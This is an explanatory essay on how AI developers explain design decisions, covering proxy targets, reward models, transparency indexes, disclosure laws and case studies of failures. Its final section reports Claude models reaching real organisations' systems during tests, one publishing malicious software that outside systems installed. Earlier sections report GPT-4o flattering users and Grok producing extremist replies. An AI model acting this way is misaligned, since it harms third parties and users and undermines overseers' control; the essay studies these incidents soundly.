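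The staff first agreed that a good lead was one that a particular dealer could finance. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, so the team turned to credit scores. US law prevented the company from getting exact scores without each person's consent. CarCorp had only approximate ranges for about 10% of its leads, and these came from different suppliers and overlapped. Business analysts then pointed to market research, and some industry folklore, suggesting that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of a loan, so the team defined a good lead as a person with a score above 500.

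The models did little better than a coin flip on people near the threshold, and the company halted the project. If the models had worked, an explanation of their internals would have shown which facts about a person predicted a score above 500. It would not have covered the dealers, the missing data or the law, which together explain why the company was trying to predict this.

CarCorp's target also didn't come from a single decision by one person, so an explanation that says "management chose the target" would oversimplify what happened. Passi and Barocas found that teams negotiate such targets as they go along, rarely with explicit ethical considerations in mind. The answer to "why this target?" may therefore be that it was the only one the data allowed.

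### A model with no single purpose

The eight items also apply to a large language model, but several become vague. Enni and Assent (2021), in *Learning by Design*, set out questions for developers to answer while they build a model, beginning with its objective. The objective has to be specific enough to guide later choices. They think "detecting objects in images" may be too vague, and prefer the example of finding anomalies in a supermarket chain's water consumption to detect faults. An objective for a large language model, such as "being a helpful assistant", is vaguer than both.

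Developers partly make up for this by writing a specification of how the model should behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Such a specification is the nearest thing to a statement of purpose, but it describes what the developer intended, and training may produce something else. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model was its first to criticise the constitution's rule that it must obey certain absolute limits even if it considers them unethical.

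The bank can list and justify every input to its credit score, but a language model's developer can usually describe its training data only by category, because nobody has read it all. Anthropic, for example, describes the data for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as a proprietary mix that includes public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. A full design explanation would add the proportions, what the developers filtered out, and why.

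The training target is harder still to explain. Predicting the next word is a precise objective, but few people want a word predictor for its own sake. Developers therefore train the model further, often using human ratings. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second network, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r such that

P(raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

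The bank uses the same curve to turn a score into a probability of repayment. If the two answers score 2 and 1, raters should prefer the first about 73% of the time. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

As at CarCorp, a proxy has replaced the original goal. "Helpful" first came to mean what raters preferred when following particular instructions, and then what a network predicts they would prefer. The developer can disclose the instructions and say who the raters were. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends also recording which reward models and training runs used the ratings. But the final target is itself a trained network, as hard to interpret as any other, so even a perfect design explanation could not state exactly what the training rewarded.

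Each release test is precise, but nobody can say how well the tests represent everything that people will do with the model. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that, six days after publication, the company clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training and added that the absence of failures does not establish reliability across settings. When a test was built matters because developers may have trained a model, deliberately or not, to do well on tests that already existed. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but a bank would still have to decide whether Astra was safe enough for its own customers.

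Deployment choices are easier to identify. They include the system prompt, filters, permitted uses and monitoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. If Fable refuses a question that Mythos answers, the reason is those safeguards and Anthropic's decision to add them, so an explanation of the model's internals would not include it.

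Users may not notice such a choice. The blogger Willison (2026) pointed to a passage in the 319-page card for Fable 5 about safeguards that made the model less effective at helping people build frontier language models. Users got no sign that the safeguards were operating, so people knew of them only because Anthropic had disclosed them. Anthropic later changed this.

### When one firm builds the model and another deploys it

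Ojewale and colleagues describe an imaginary bank that buys access to a language model and turns it into an assistant for mortgage questions. The bank fine-tunes the model on old customer-service transcripts, connects it to its product catalogue, writes the prompts and adds its own filters. Months later, a customer follows the assistant's guidance and learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage was unsuitable. To find out why the assistant recommended it, investigators would need to question both the bank and the company that supplied the model.

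| Question | What the developer can explain | What the bank can explain |
|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | The general aims and permitted uses | Why it wanted a mortgage assistant |
| What data shaped it? | The original training data and ratings | The transcripts used for fine-tuning |
| What limits its answers? | The built-in safeguards | The prompts, catalogue and added filters |
| How well does it work? | The general release tests | Tests on mortgage questions |
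| What happens to the answers? | Usually very little | Who sees them and when staff step in |
| What has changed? | New versions of the model | New prompts, settings and emergency fixes |

The bank's half may be as hard to assemble as the developer's. According to Ojewale and colleagues, the information in many current deployments is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

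The developer and the bank may both be unable to explain why this model was suitable for mortgage advice. The developer may never have tested it for that, and the bank can't examine the original training data. Ojewale and colleagues hold the bank responsible for the explanation, because choosing a model means accepting its limitations and the risk that the developer will change it. They want the bank to record the exact version, the developer's documents it relied on, and the uses it intended or ruled out.

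This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the principle of Loi and colleagues that a system's designer and user should have the same goal, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot share every customer's particular goals. A weaker but workable principle seems to be that the bank's purpose should fall within the uses the developer permits, and that the bank should have its own reasons and tests for anything more specific.

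People may use an older system for a purpose its designers didn't have in mind. Selbst and Barocas note that COMPAS, the risk score that ProPublica investigated, was originally meant to identify prisoners who would need more help from social services on release. Courts now commonly use it to decide whom to detain before trial. The original designers' reasons don't explain or justify that use.

### Which documents hold the answers?

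Several kinds of document cover parts of the list. A datasheet describes a dataset, including why and how its creators assembled it. A model card gives facts about a finished model, especially its performance and fairness, and a system card adds the safeguards and the preparations for release. A specification of behaviour describes how the developer wanted the system to behave. A safety case, or assurance case, connects the aims to the evidence. Kroll describes it as a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system operates as intended.

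Some companies also publish frameworks that set out their procedures in advance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes how the company assesses and reduces severe risks from the models it covers. A framework like this explains the procedure for a release decision, but not why the company released a particular model.

Rejected alternatives are most likely to be missing, because most of these documents describe only the final product. Selbst and Barocas propose an impact statement modelled on those that American environmental law requires. Developers would have to discuss the options they turned down, the likely effects of each, and the option of doing nothing. The lender, for example, would have to report who would have got loans under each target.

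A card also describes a system at only one point in time. Ojewale and colleagues propose supplementing cards with an *audit trail*, a running record, protected against tampering, that links each technical change to the person who approved it and the reasons given. Software tests can serve some of the same purposes, and Kroll notes that engineers often consider them the most up-to-date documentation of a system. For example, a test that fails whenever the bank's model receives an applicant's surname records the requirement that the model not receive it, and checks that requirement each time the software changes.

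An organisation that keeps such records can answer many questions without any special technique. *Explaining AI in practice*, by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, says an organisation can draw the information for most of the guidance's explanation types from its governance decisions and documentation. The guidance covers the model's logic separately, with advice on choosing interpretable models and on tools for examining models that are not interpretable.

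### Why records made at the time are worth more

Selbst and Barocas imagine a lawsuit over a credit model that uses social-media data and disproportionately refuses black applicants. A lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with creditworthiness. The engineer can only answer that the two are correlated in the data, or make up a story, perhaps that people choose friends with similar habits. The story may have nothing to do with how the model works. But if the team recorded that it tested the model with and without the social-media data, and that including the data reduced the racial disparity, the engineer has a real reason to give. The court might not accept it, but the other side's experts could repeat the test.

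Memory is a poor substitute for written records, even when there is no lawsuit. After CarCorp halted its project, the data scientist blamed the data, while a business analyst, explaining why scores above 500 were hard to predict, said that there are thousands of reasons for bad credit and no way to capture them all. By then, the account of what went wrong no longer included the company's original aim of keeping its dealers happy.

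Some facts about how a system was built cannot be recovered later. BookCorpus, a collection of books that researchers used to train the influential early language model BERT, long lacked proper documentation. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) presents a retrospective datasheet for it and reports copyright violations, duplicated books and a skewed mix of genres. The files came from the original creators' website and matched many of the published statistics, so they were probably the original collection or something close to it. But it remained unclear whether BERT was trained on that version.

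Another advantage of a record made beforehand is that later evidence can show it to be wrong. Enni and Assent want developers to write down what patterns they expect a model to use, as a "*pre hoc*" explanation that people can later compare with the model's behaviour. They liken this to preregistration, in which scientists publish their plan before they see the results. Developers of image-recognition networks, for instance, had assumed that the networks recognise objects by building up shapes, but later experiments showed that the networks relied heavily on texture. The designers' reason for choosing that type of network was sincere, but it described the network's behaviour badly.

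A dated, tamper-proof log shows when someone gave a reason, but not whether it was the real reason, and a team that expects a lawsuit may write its minutes with the court in mind. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) adds that although some standards are meant to produce records that go some way towards justification, the records themselves can't settle whether the justification succeeds. Comparing documents written for different purposes helps. If the minutes say that the lender chose its target to protect borrowers, but the budget request from the same month mentions only profit, the budget request is probably the better guide to the real reason.

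## Do developers explain their design decisions, and can outsiders check?

Developers of large models publish a lot about how they tested a model, much less about what they trained it on, and very little about the options they rejected. Outsiders can check some of the facts, but checking the developers' reasons usually takes documents or witnesses that only a regulator or a court can demand.

### How much do companies disclose?

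The broadest measurement is an index that researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published three times since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 100 questions, each worth one point, about how companies build their main models, what the models are like and how people use them. The team contacted 23 companies, and seven sent in answers. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team searched public sources for answers. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

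The 13 companies averaged about 41 points. IBM got 95, while Midjourney and xAI got 14 each. Companies disclosed the least about the size and composition of their training data, earning 15% of the available points, followed by the amount and type of use (25%) and the computing power behind the model (26%). No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorized test material.

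The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The latest fall is hard to interpret, because 55 of the questions were new, only nine were unchanged, and the team had made several stricter. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for computing power and energy in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, adds that the share of contacted companies willing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

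Even a score of 100 would not mean that a developer had explained its design. Most of the questions are about facts, such as the amount of data or the name of the cloud provider. A few are about purpose, such as why the developer generated synthetic data, but none is about which alternatives it rejected. A developer can also earn some points by naming another firm that holds the information instead of providing it. The Index gives points for answers that are detailed enough, but a detailed answer is not necessarily true.

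### Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compared

The table gives the Index's percentages as numbers of questions for three leading developers, with IBM for comparison. It covers everything the companies had made public about their main mid-2025 models, including their system cards.

| Subject of the questions | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | OpenAI (o3) | IBM (Granite 3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
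| How the developer acquired its data | 3 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Size and composition of the data | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Computing power | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Risks and tests for them | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Safeguards in the model | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| How the model should behave | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
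| All 100 questions | 46 | 41 | 35 | 95 |

Several of the questions about acquiring data cover what instructions developers give the people they pay to produce it, where those people live and what they earn. The instructions matter because they are part of the model's objective. OpenAI answered one of the 12 questions about acquiring data. On training objectives in general, Wan and colleagues found that only about half of the 13 companies described the stages of training and what each was for, fewer than in earlier editions.

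Companies have kept this balance in more recent cards. Even Anthropic's very long card for Claude Fable 5 describes the training data only by broad category. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* described the data descriptions in the 2025 cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 as very brief and far less detailed than European law requires.

The cards are better on known failures. Anthropic admitted that its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were open to doubt, and OpenAI admitted the same about its tests of GPT-6 Astra. Such admissions deserve more trust than most corporate statements, since a company gains little by inventing them. They also give rivals less help in building a model than disclosures about data do. But they can invite lawsuits, and Wan and colleagues found only four companies that tested for risks before release and published the results at the time: AI21 Labs, Anthropic,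 IBM and OpenAI.

### Why companies hold back

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training method and how the company had assembled the data. OpenAI cited competition and safety, two of the usual reasons for withholding such details.

Competition is a strong reason to keep some details secret. A developer may spend millions of dollars on experiments to find the best mixture of data, and if it published the proportions, a rival could copy them for free. The law protects such information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. xAI relied on this protection when it sued California in December 2025 over a law on training data.

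IBM answered every question about data and computing power, but this is weak evidence against the argument because IBM had less to lose from openness than OpenAI, and more to gain. By its own estimate, it spent about $10 million on its Granite 3 8B model, a small sum by the standards of the largest developers, and it sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying. A better reply to the argument is that a company can explain many of its decisions without revealing how to build the model. "We left out medical forums to protect patients' privacy" would be of little use to a competitor. The company can also show the sensitive parts to an auditor who has promised confidentiality.

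Security is a good reason to withhold details of a safeguard that attackers could use to defeat it, but it is less convincing as a general excuse for withholding information. Wan and colleagues asked how companies protect their models' parameters from theft, which is about as sensitive as any question on their list, and eight of the 13 companies gave an adequate answer. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, though both cite security as a reason for leaving other questions unanswered.

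Copyright litigation gives developers another motive to withhold the sources of their training data, because any source they name could become evidence against them. That doesn't justify their silence, because authors who don't know whether a developer used their books have no practical way to enforce their rights.

In *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) accept that social networks have legitimate secrets, but think much of their resistance to transparency comes from wanting to avoid looking bad. They cite Meta executives who worried about "giving away too much" after users found unflattering data.

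### What the law requires developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to demanding a design explanation. Since 2 August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including the key design choices, the rationale and assumptions behind them, what the model is meant to optimise, and how the developer obtained and selected the data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers have to show this documentation only on request, and only to national authorities or the AI Office, which enforces these rules within the European Commission.

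The public gets a summary of the training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe the official template, a six-page form. It asks for:

- the developer, the model and the general types of data
- the sources, divided into public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else
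- how the developer respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents the template as a "common minimal baseline". The template is mainly an inventory, so a developer could complete it honestly without explaining why it chose one source over another. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries.

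California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to people in the state to post a high-level summary of their training data. Developers must name the sources or owners of the datasets and state whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information. They must also describe how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose, and why they cleaned or modified the data. Developers therefore have to publish a few of their reasons, although these can be very general because the summary only has to be "high-level".

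SB 53 covers catastrophic risk and doesn't require developers to describe their training data. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, for each new model, a report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. They may black out trade secrets, but must describe what sort of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

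Under these rules, officials get the fullest account of a developer's reasons, while the public gets lists and risk summaries. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that both voluntary commitments and recent legislation increasingly favour private disclosure, and argues that this can't create the trust that public disclosure does. But officials with legal powers may be better able than the public to check whether a developer's account is true.

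### What developers have published in Europe

For the first year, European authorities could not penalise developers for ignoring the summary requirement, and most ignored it. On 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries, none from a major developer. Enforcement began on 2 August. Five days later, the research group behind the study, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39. By early December, its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one but lacked it.

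The prospect of fines seems to have done more to get documents published than to make them detailed. The lab grades each summary for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether someone such as an author could act on it). GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Fable 5.1's got a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro's got a C+ and a C. Small developers of open models, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, got the best grades.

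AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the reasons for the low grades. No developer named the websites it crawled, though the template asks for them. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without identifying which of its many dated versions they used. None mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits. Some of the wording was also vague. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" a certain measure to filter out illegal content, which would be true even if it had never done so.

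A company can look open by one measure and closed by another. IBM and Writer came first and second in the Index, yet the lab could not find the required summaries for several of IBM's Granite 4 models or for two of Writer's. The lab's list is preliminary, and the documents may exist somewhere the researchers did not look. They complain that even published summaries are very hard to find.

Even if developers got better grades, outsiders who can't see the training data still couldn't establish whether a developer's list of sources is complete or includes sources it didn't use.

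### Do developers know their own reasons?

A developer knows more about its decisions than any outsider, but that knowledge may be spread across hundreds of people who each know a small part. One team chooses the data, another writes the instructions for raters, and managers who took part in neither decision approve the release. The person who writes the system card has to collect these accounts, and may never learn that the data team dropped a source because a licence had expired rather than because the material was poor.

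A company can also tidy its account of a decision while putting it together. For the Index, Wan and colleagues gave companies four weeks, with extensions, to gather answers from different teams and vet what to release. Vetting is legitimate, but reviewers are more likely to delete an awkward reason than to add one. Different teams may also give different reasons, since even the CarCorp staff, who had worked on one project together, disagreed about why it had failed.

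Outsiders can ask about a design decision more easily if they know who made it, but only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed how they organise the teams behind their main models. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way of complying with the Act, partly fills this gap for severe risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. A regulator could then question the person who owned a given risk. Outsiders have no similar way to find out who chose the training data or the instructions to raters.

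### Who can check?

Outsiders need different checks for different claims. If a developer says that a filter blocks questions about explosives, any user can test it by asking some. If the developer says that it chose the filter to protect children and not to please advertisers, testing can't show whether that is true, and someone has to read the developer's internal emails.

Claims about training data fall in between, because checking them takes access but not publication. Suppose a developer denies using a certain website, but one in every 100,000 of its training documents came from there. An auditor who draws n documents at random will miss them all with probability

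(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

For 300,000 documents this is about 5%, so the auditor has a 95% chance of catching the false denial after seeing a tiny fraction of the data. The auditor would also need proof that the sample came from the data the developer used, which is one reason to keep dated records during training. Stray and colleagues argue more generally that a good audit could check whether a system does what the company claims, and give most of the benefits of publishing code and user data without publishing either.

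Regulators can require developers to answer their questions. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU AI Act allows fines for not replying and for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies, so a developer that edits its account to look better risks a fine.

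The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including some that had published no summary. It had also asked certain developers of the most advanced models about security, monitoring and the access they give to outside evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents after security incidents that summer, but the AI Office found them insufficient. This suggests that voluntary disclosure can leave out what an informed reader wants to know. The public may never see the replies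 to the formal requests, because the Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets.

**Courts** can bring out the reasons behind a developer's decisions. In American lawsuits, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its staff under oath, a process called discovery. When a group of authors sued Anthropic, the evidence showed how the company had built a library of books. Judge William Alsup wrote in his June 2025 ruling that Anthropic had acquired more than seven million pirated copies and later switched to buying and scanning printed books. He also gave a motive, quoting chief executive Dario Amodei on avoiding a "legal/practice/business slog". No system card has explained so frankly why a developer chose its data. But discovery covers only what is relevant to the dispute, and it requires someone with grounds to sue. Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion before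 a trial could bring out more.

**Whistleblowers** can tell a regulator which documents to ask for. The AI Office has opened a reporting channel for them. SB 53 protects employees who report certain catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee may know only one team's side of a decision, so their report is more useful as a starting point than as a finding.

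Outsiders without legal powers have also corrected a company's account. In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score that put it second on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta had noted that the score belonged to an "experimental" chat version, but many readers thought it described the model they could download. LMArena's operators then said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. Because Meta had released the downloadable model for anyone to run, they could test it too, and it came 32nd. A leaderboard could not have exposed a false account of why Meta chose its training data.

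## Can a failure be explained without looking inside the model?

After a failure, an organisation often blames one of its own decisions and reverses it. If the explanation is right, the trouble should stop, so outsiders can check it in a way that ordinary disclosure doesn't allow. Across four well-known failures between 2020 and 2026, this check varied widely in how much it could establish.

### England's exam grades in 2020

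On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the coronavirus. Pupils would instead get the grade they would most likely have achieved, according to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* by Ofqual, England's exam regulator. The education secretary had also instructed Ofqual to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years, and teachers' assessments were too generous for that.

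Ofqual therefore asked each school to grade its pupils and rank them in every subject, and used a formula to decide how many of each grade the school would get. For A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, the core of the formula was

P = C + r(q − p)

P is the share of a school's pupils who should get a particular grade in a subject, and C is the share who got it there in the previous three years. The other terms correct for differences between year groups. Ofqual used pupils' results in earlier exams to estimate the share who would get the grade this year (q) and the share expected to have got it in the previous years (p). The proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results were on record is r. The school's pupils then received the available grades in the order their teachers had ranked them.

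Suppose a class has 20 pupils, and the teachers think the best one deserves an A*, the top grade. None of the 60 pupils who took the subject there in the last three years got one, so C is 0. This year's class is slightly stronger, with an expected 4% at A* compared with 2% for the earlier pupils, and 18 of the 20 pupils have earlier results on record. Then P = 0 + 0.9 × (0.04 − 0.02) = 0.018, which is about a third of a pupil in a class of 20, so nobody gets an A* and the best pupil gets an A. At a school where 10% of past pupils had got an A*, P would be 0.118, enough for two pupils, and the same pupil would have kept the A*. This example leaves out a later step in which Ofqual adjusted grade boundaries nationally. The pupil's own exam record made almost no difference, because it entered the formula only as part of the class's figures.

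Ofqual made an exception for schools with few entries in a subject. It used the teachers' grades if there were five or fewer entries, and gave them partial weight if there were up to about 15. Private schools teach more classes of that size, so they gained from the exception.

When the results came out on 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades in England were lower than the teachers' assessments, mostly by one grade. Ofqual published its method the same day in a 319-page report (FE News, *Awarding GCSE, AS & A levels in summer 2020*). Anyone with the school's data could then work out why a grade had fallen. This did not settle the dispute. "Nobody at your school has had an A* lately" was an accurate explanation of how the system worked inside, but people objected to a system designed to grade students that way.

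Four days later the government and Ofqual dropped the formula. Pupils got the teachers' grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records. No pupil could then get less than the teachers' grade, so the end of the reductions gave no new evidence about their cause. The reversal also couldn't show whether the formula had been right about any particular pupil. Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) could compare calculated, teacher-assessed and final grades with one another, but not with exam results, because pupils hadn't sat the exams.

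One part of the process remained opaque, because no published formula covered how a teacher decided who ranked third in the class and who ranked fourth.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI saw over the weekend that something was wrong and changed the system prompt late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

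OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback, according to the explanation reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's forum. Willison (2025) found this explanation thin, but compared OpenAI's second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to the reports engineers write after a good investigation of an outage. The second explanation deals separately with how the model became sycophantic and why the company released it anyway.

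The first part concerns training, where OpenAI combines several reward signals to score a model's answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how that could happen:

reward = main signal + w × user feedback

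Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w, the weight on user feedback, is 0.3, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.95 to 0.87. If w is 0.6, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.14 to 1.10, and training starts to favour flattery although nobody has changed the main signal or decided to reward flattery.

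The second part of the explanation is why OpenAI released the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk and the company's specification discouraged it. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

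All of this evidence came from the company's knowledge of what it had changed, tested and decided. That is enough to explain the release decision. An account of the model's parameters would add nothing, and a company has little reason to falsely claim that it overruled its own testers.

The training part is less certain. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and said only that each change may have played a part. It named three candidates: user feedback, memory and fresher data. The rollback removed every change at once, so it confirms that something in the update caused the flattery, but not that the thumbs-up ratings did. Finding out would require training further versions with some of the changes left out.

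A fix can work without addressing the cause of a failure, so its success is weak evidence for any explanation. According to OpenAI, changing the system prompt on Sunday night reduced much of the harm, but OpenAI did not attribute the problem to the prompt. Undoing the decision suspected of causing the failure is a better test.

### What xAI said about Grok

Instructions are much easier to undo than training, and xAI has several times blamed instructions for the behaviour of Grok, its chatbot on X. The simplest case was in February 2025, when users noticed a line in Grok's published system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed a new employee and said the company had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. Anyone who read the line could see what Grok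 had been told to do.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company reversed the change and promised to publish its prompts. The off-topic replies stopped, which fits xAI's explanation, and an instruction about one topic would also account for Grok suddenly raising it in unrelated conversations. But xAI did not say who had made the change or why, which would have been the most interesting part of the design explanation.

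The July failure, in which Grok praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories, was worse and harder to explain. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI traced it to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which had accidentally restored old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that it led Grok to draw on users' existing posts even when these were extremist. xAI said it had run experiments to find the lines responsible, which included instructions not to worry about offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI then deleted the old code.

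*xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* quotes the company as saying that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Musk, who owns xAI, was less sure. On 9 July he had said that Grok was too compliant with users' prompts. On 12 July, the day of xAI's apology, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to the technology site Maginative. This puts at least some of the blame on what the model had learned in training.

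Both explanations could be right. The lines that xAI blamed do not mention Hitler, and another model given the same lines might have produced nothing worse than rude jokes. Removing them can show that Grok would not have behaved as it did that week without them, but not that they were enough on their own. Giving them to a different model would help separate the two explanations.

A second change also makes the public evidence harder to interpret. On 6 July xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, and on 8 July it removed the line. Two suspect instructions therefore disappeared at about the same time, and xAI had also paused the bot. xAI's experiments on individual lines are better evidence than Grok's recovery, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account of the results.

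### Claude models in real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests, built by an outside firm called Irregular, asked a model to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two firms. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend.

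By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and revised its explanation. It still held that the models could reach outside systems because of a misconfigured test, and that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated one. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits, and the safeguards that ship with released models were switched off, as is usual in such tests. But these facts don't explain what the models did with their access during runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic attributed that behavior to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it pursues the task even if this could cause harm.

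The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. In its July explanation, Anthropic largely accepted these statements as evidence of what the model believed. In September, it said it regretted making strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

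The new assessment relied on experiments as well as the written reasoning. In one experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but something about the situation stopped it from doing so.

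Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the record after editing what it had just seen. When signs of a real system were added just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of runs, the same as before. If the main cause had been an honest mistake about its surroundings, correcting that mistake should have made it stop more often. The model abandoned the original plan only after an explicit statement that the system was real and on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

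Another experiment suggests that the model kept going partly because of the turns it had already taken. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to leave all other systems alone, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns after reading it.

The same method found a different fault in Claude Opus 4.7, which had the same kind of misconfigured test. The model had written that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real only reduced the share of runs in which the model acted against it from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23%, mostly harmless browsing, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

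Re-running a case can also correct an overly optimistic conclusion. An internal research model recognised a real company and stopped on its own. In July, Anthropic took this as a sign that newer models might behave better. But when Anthropic restarted the model from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

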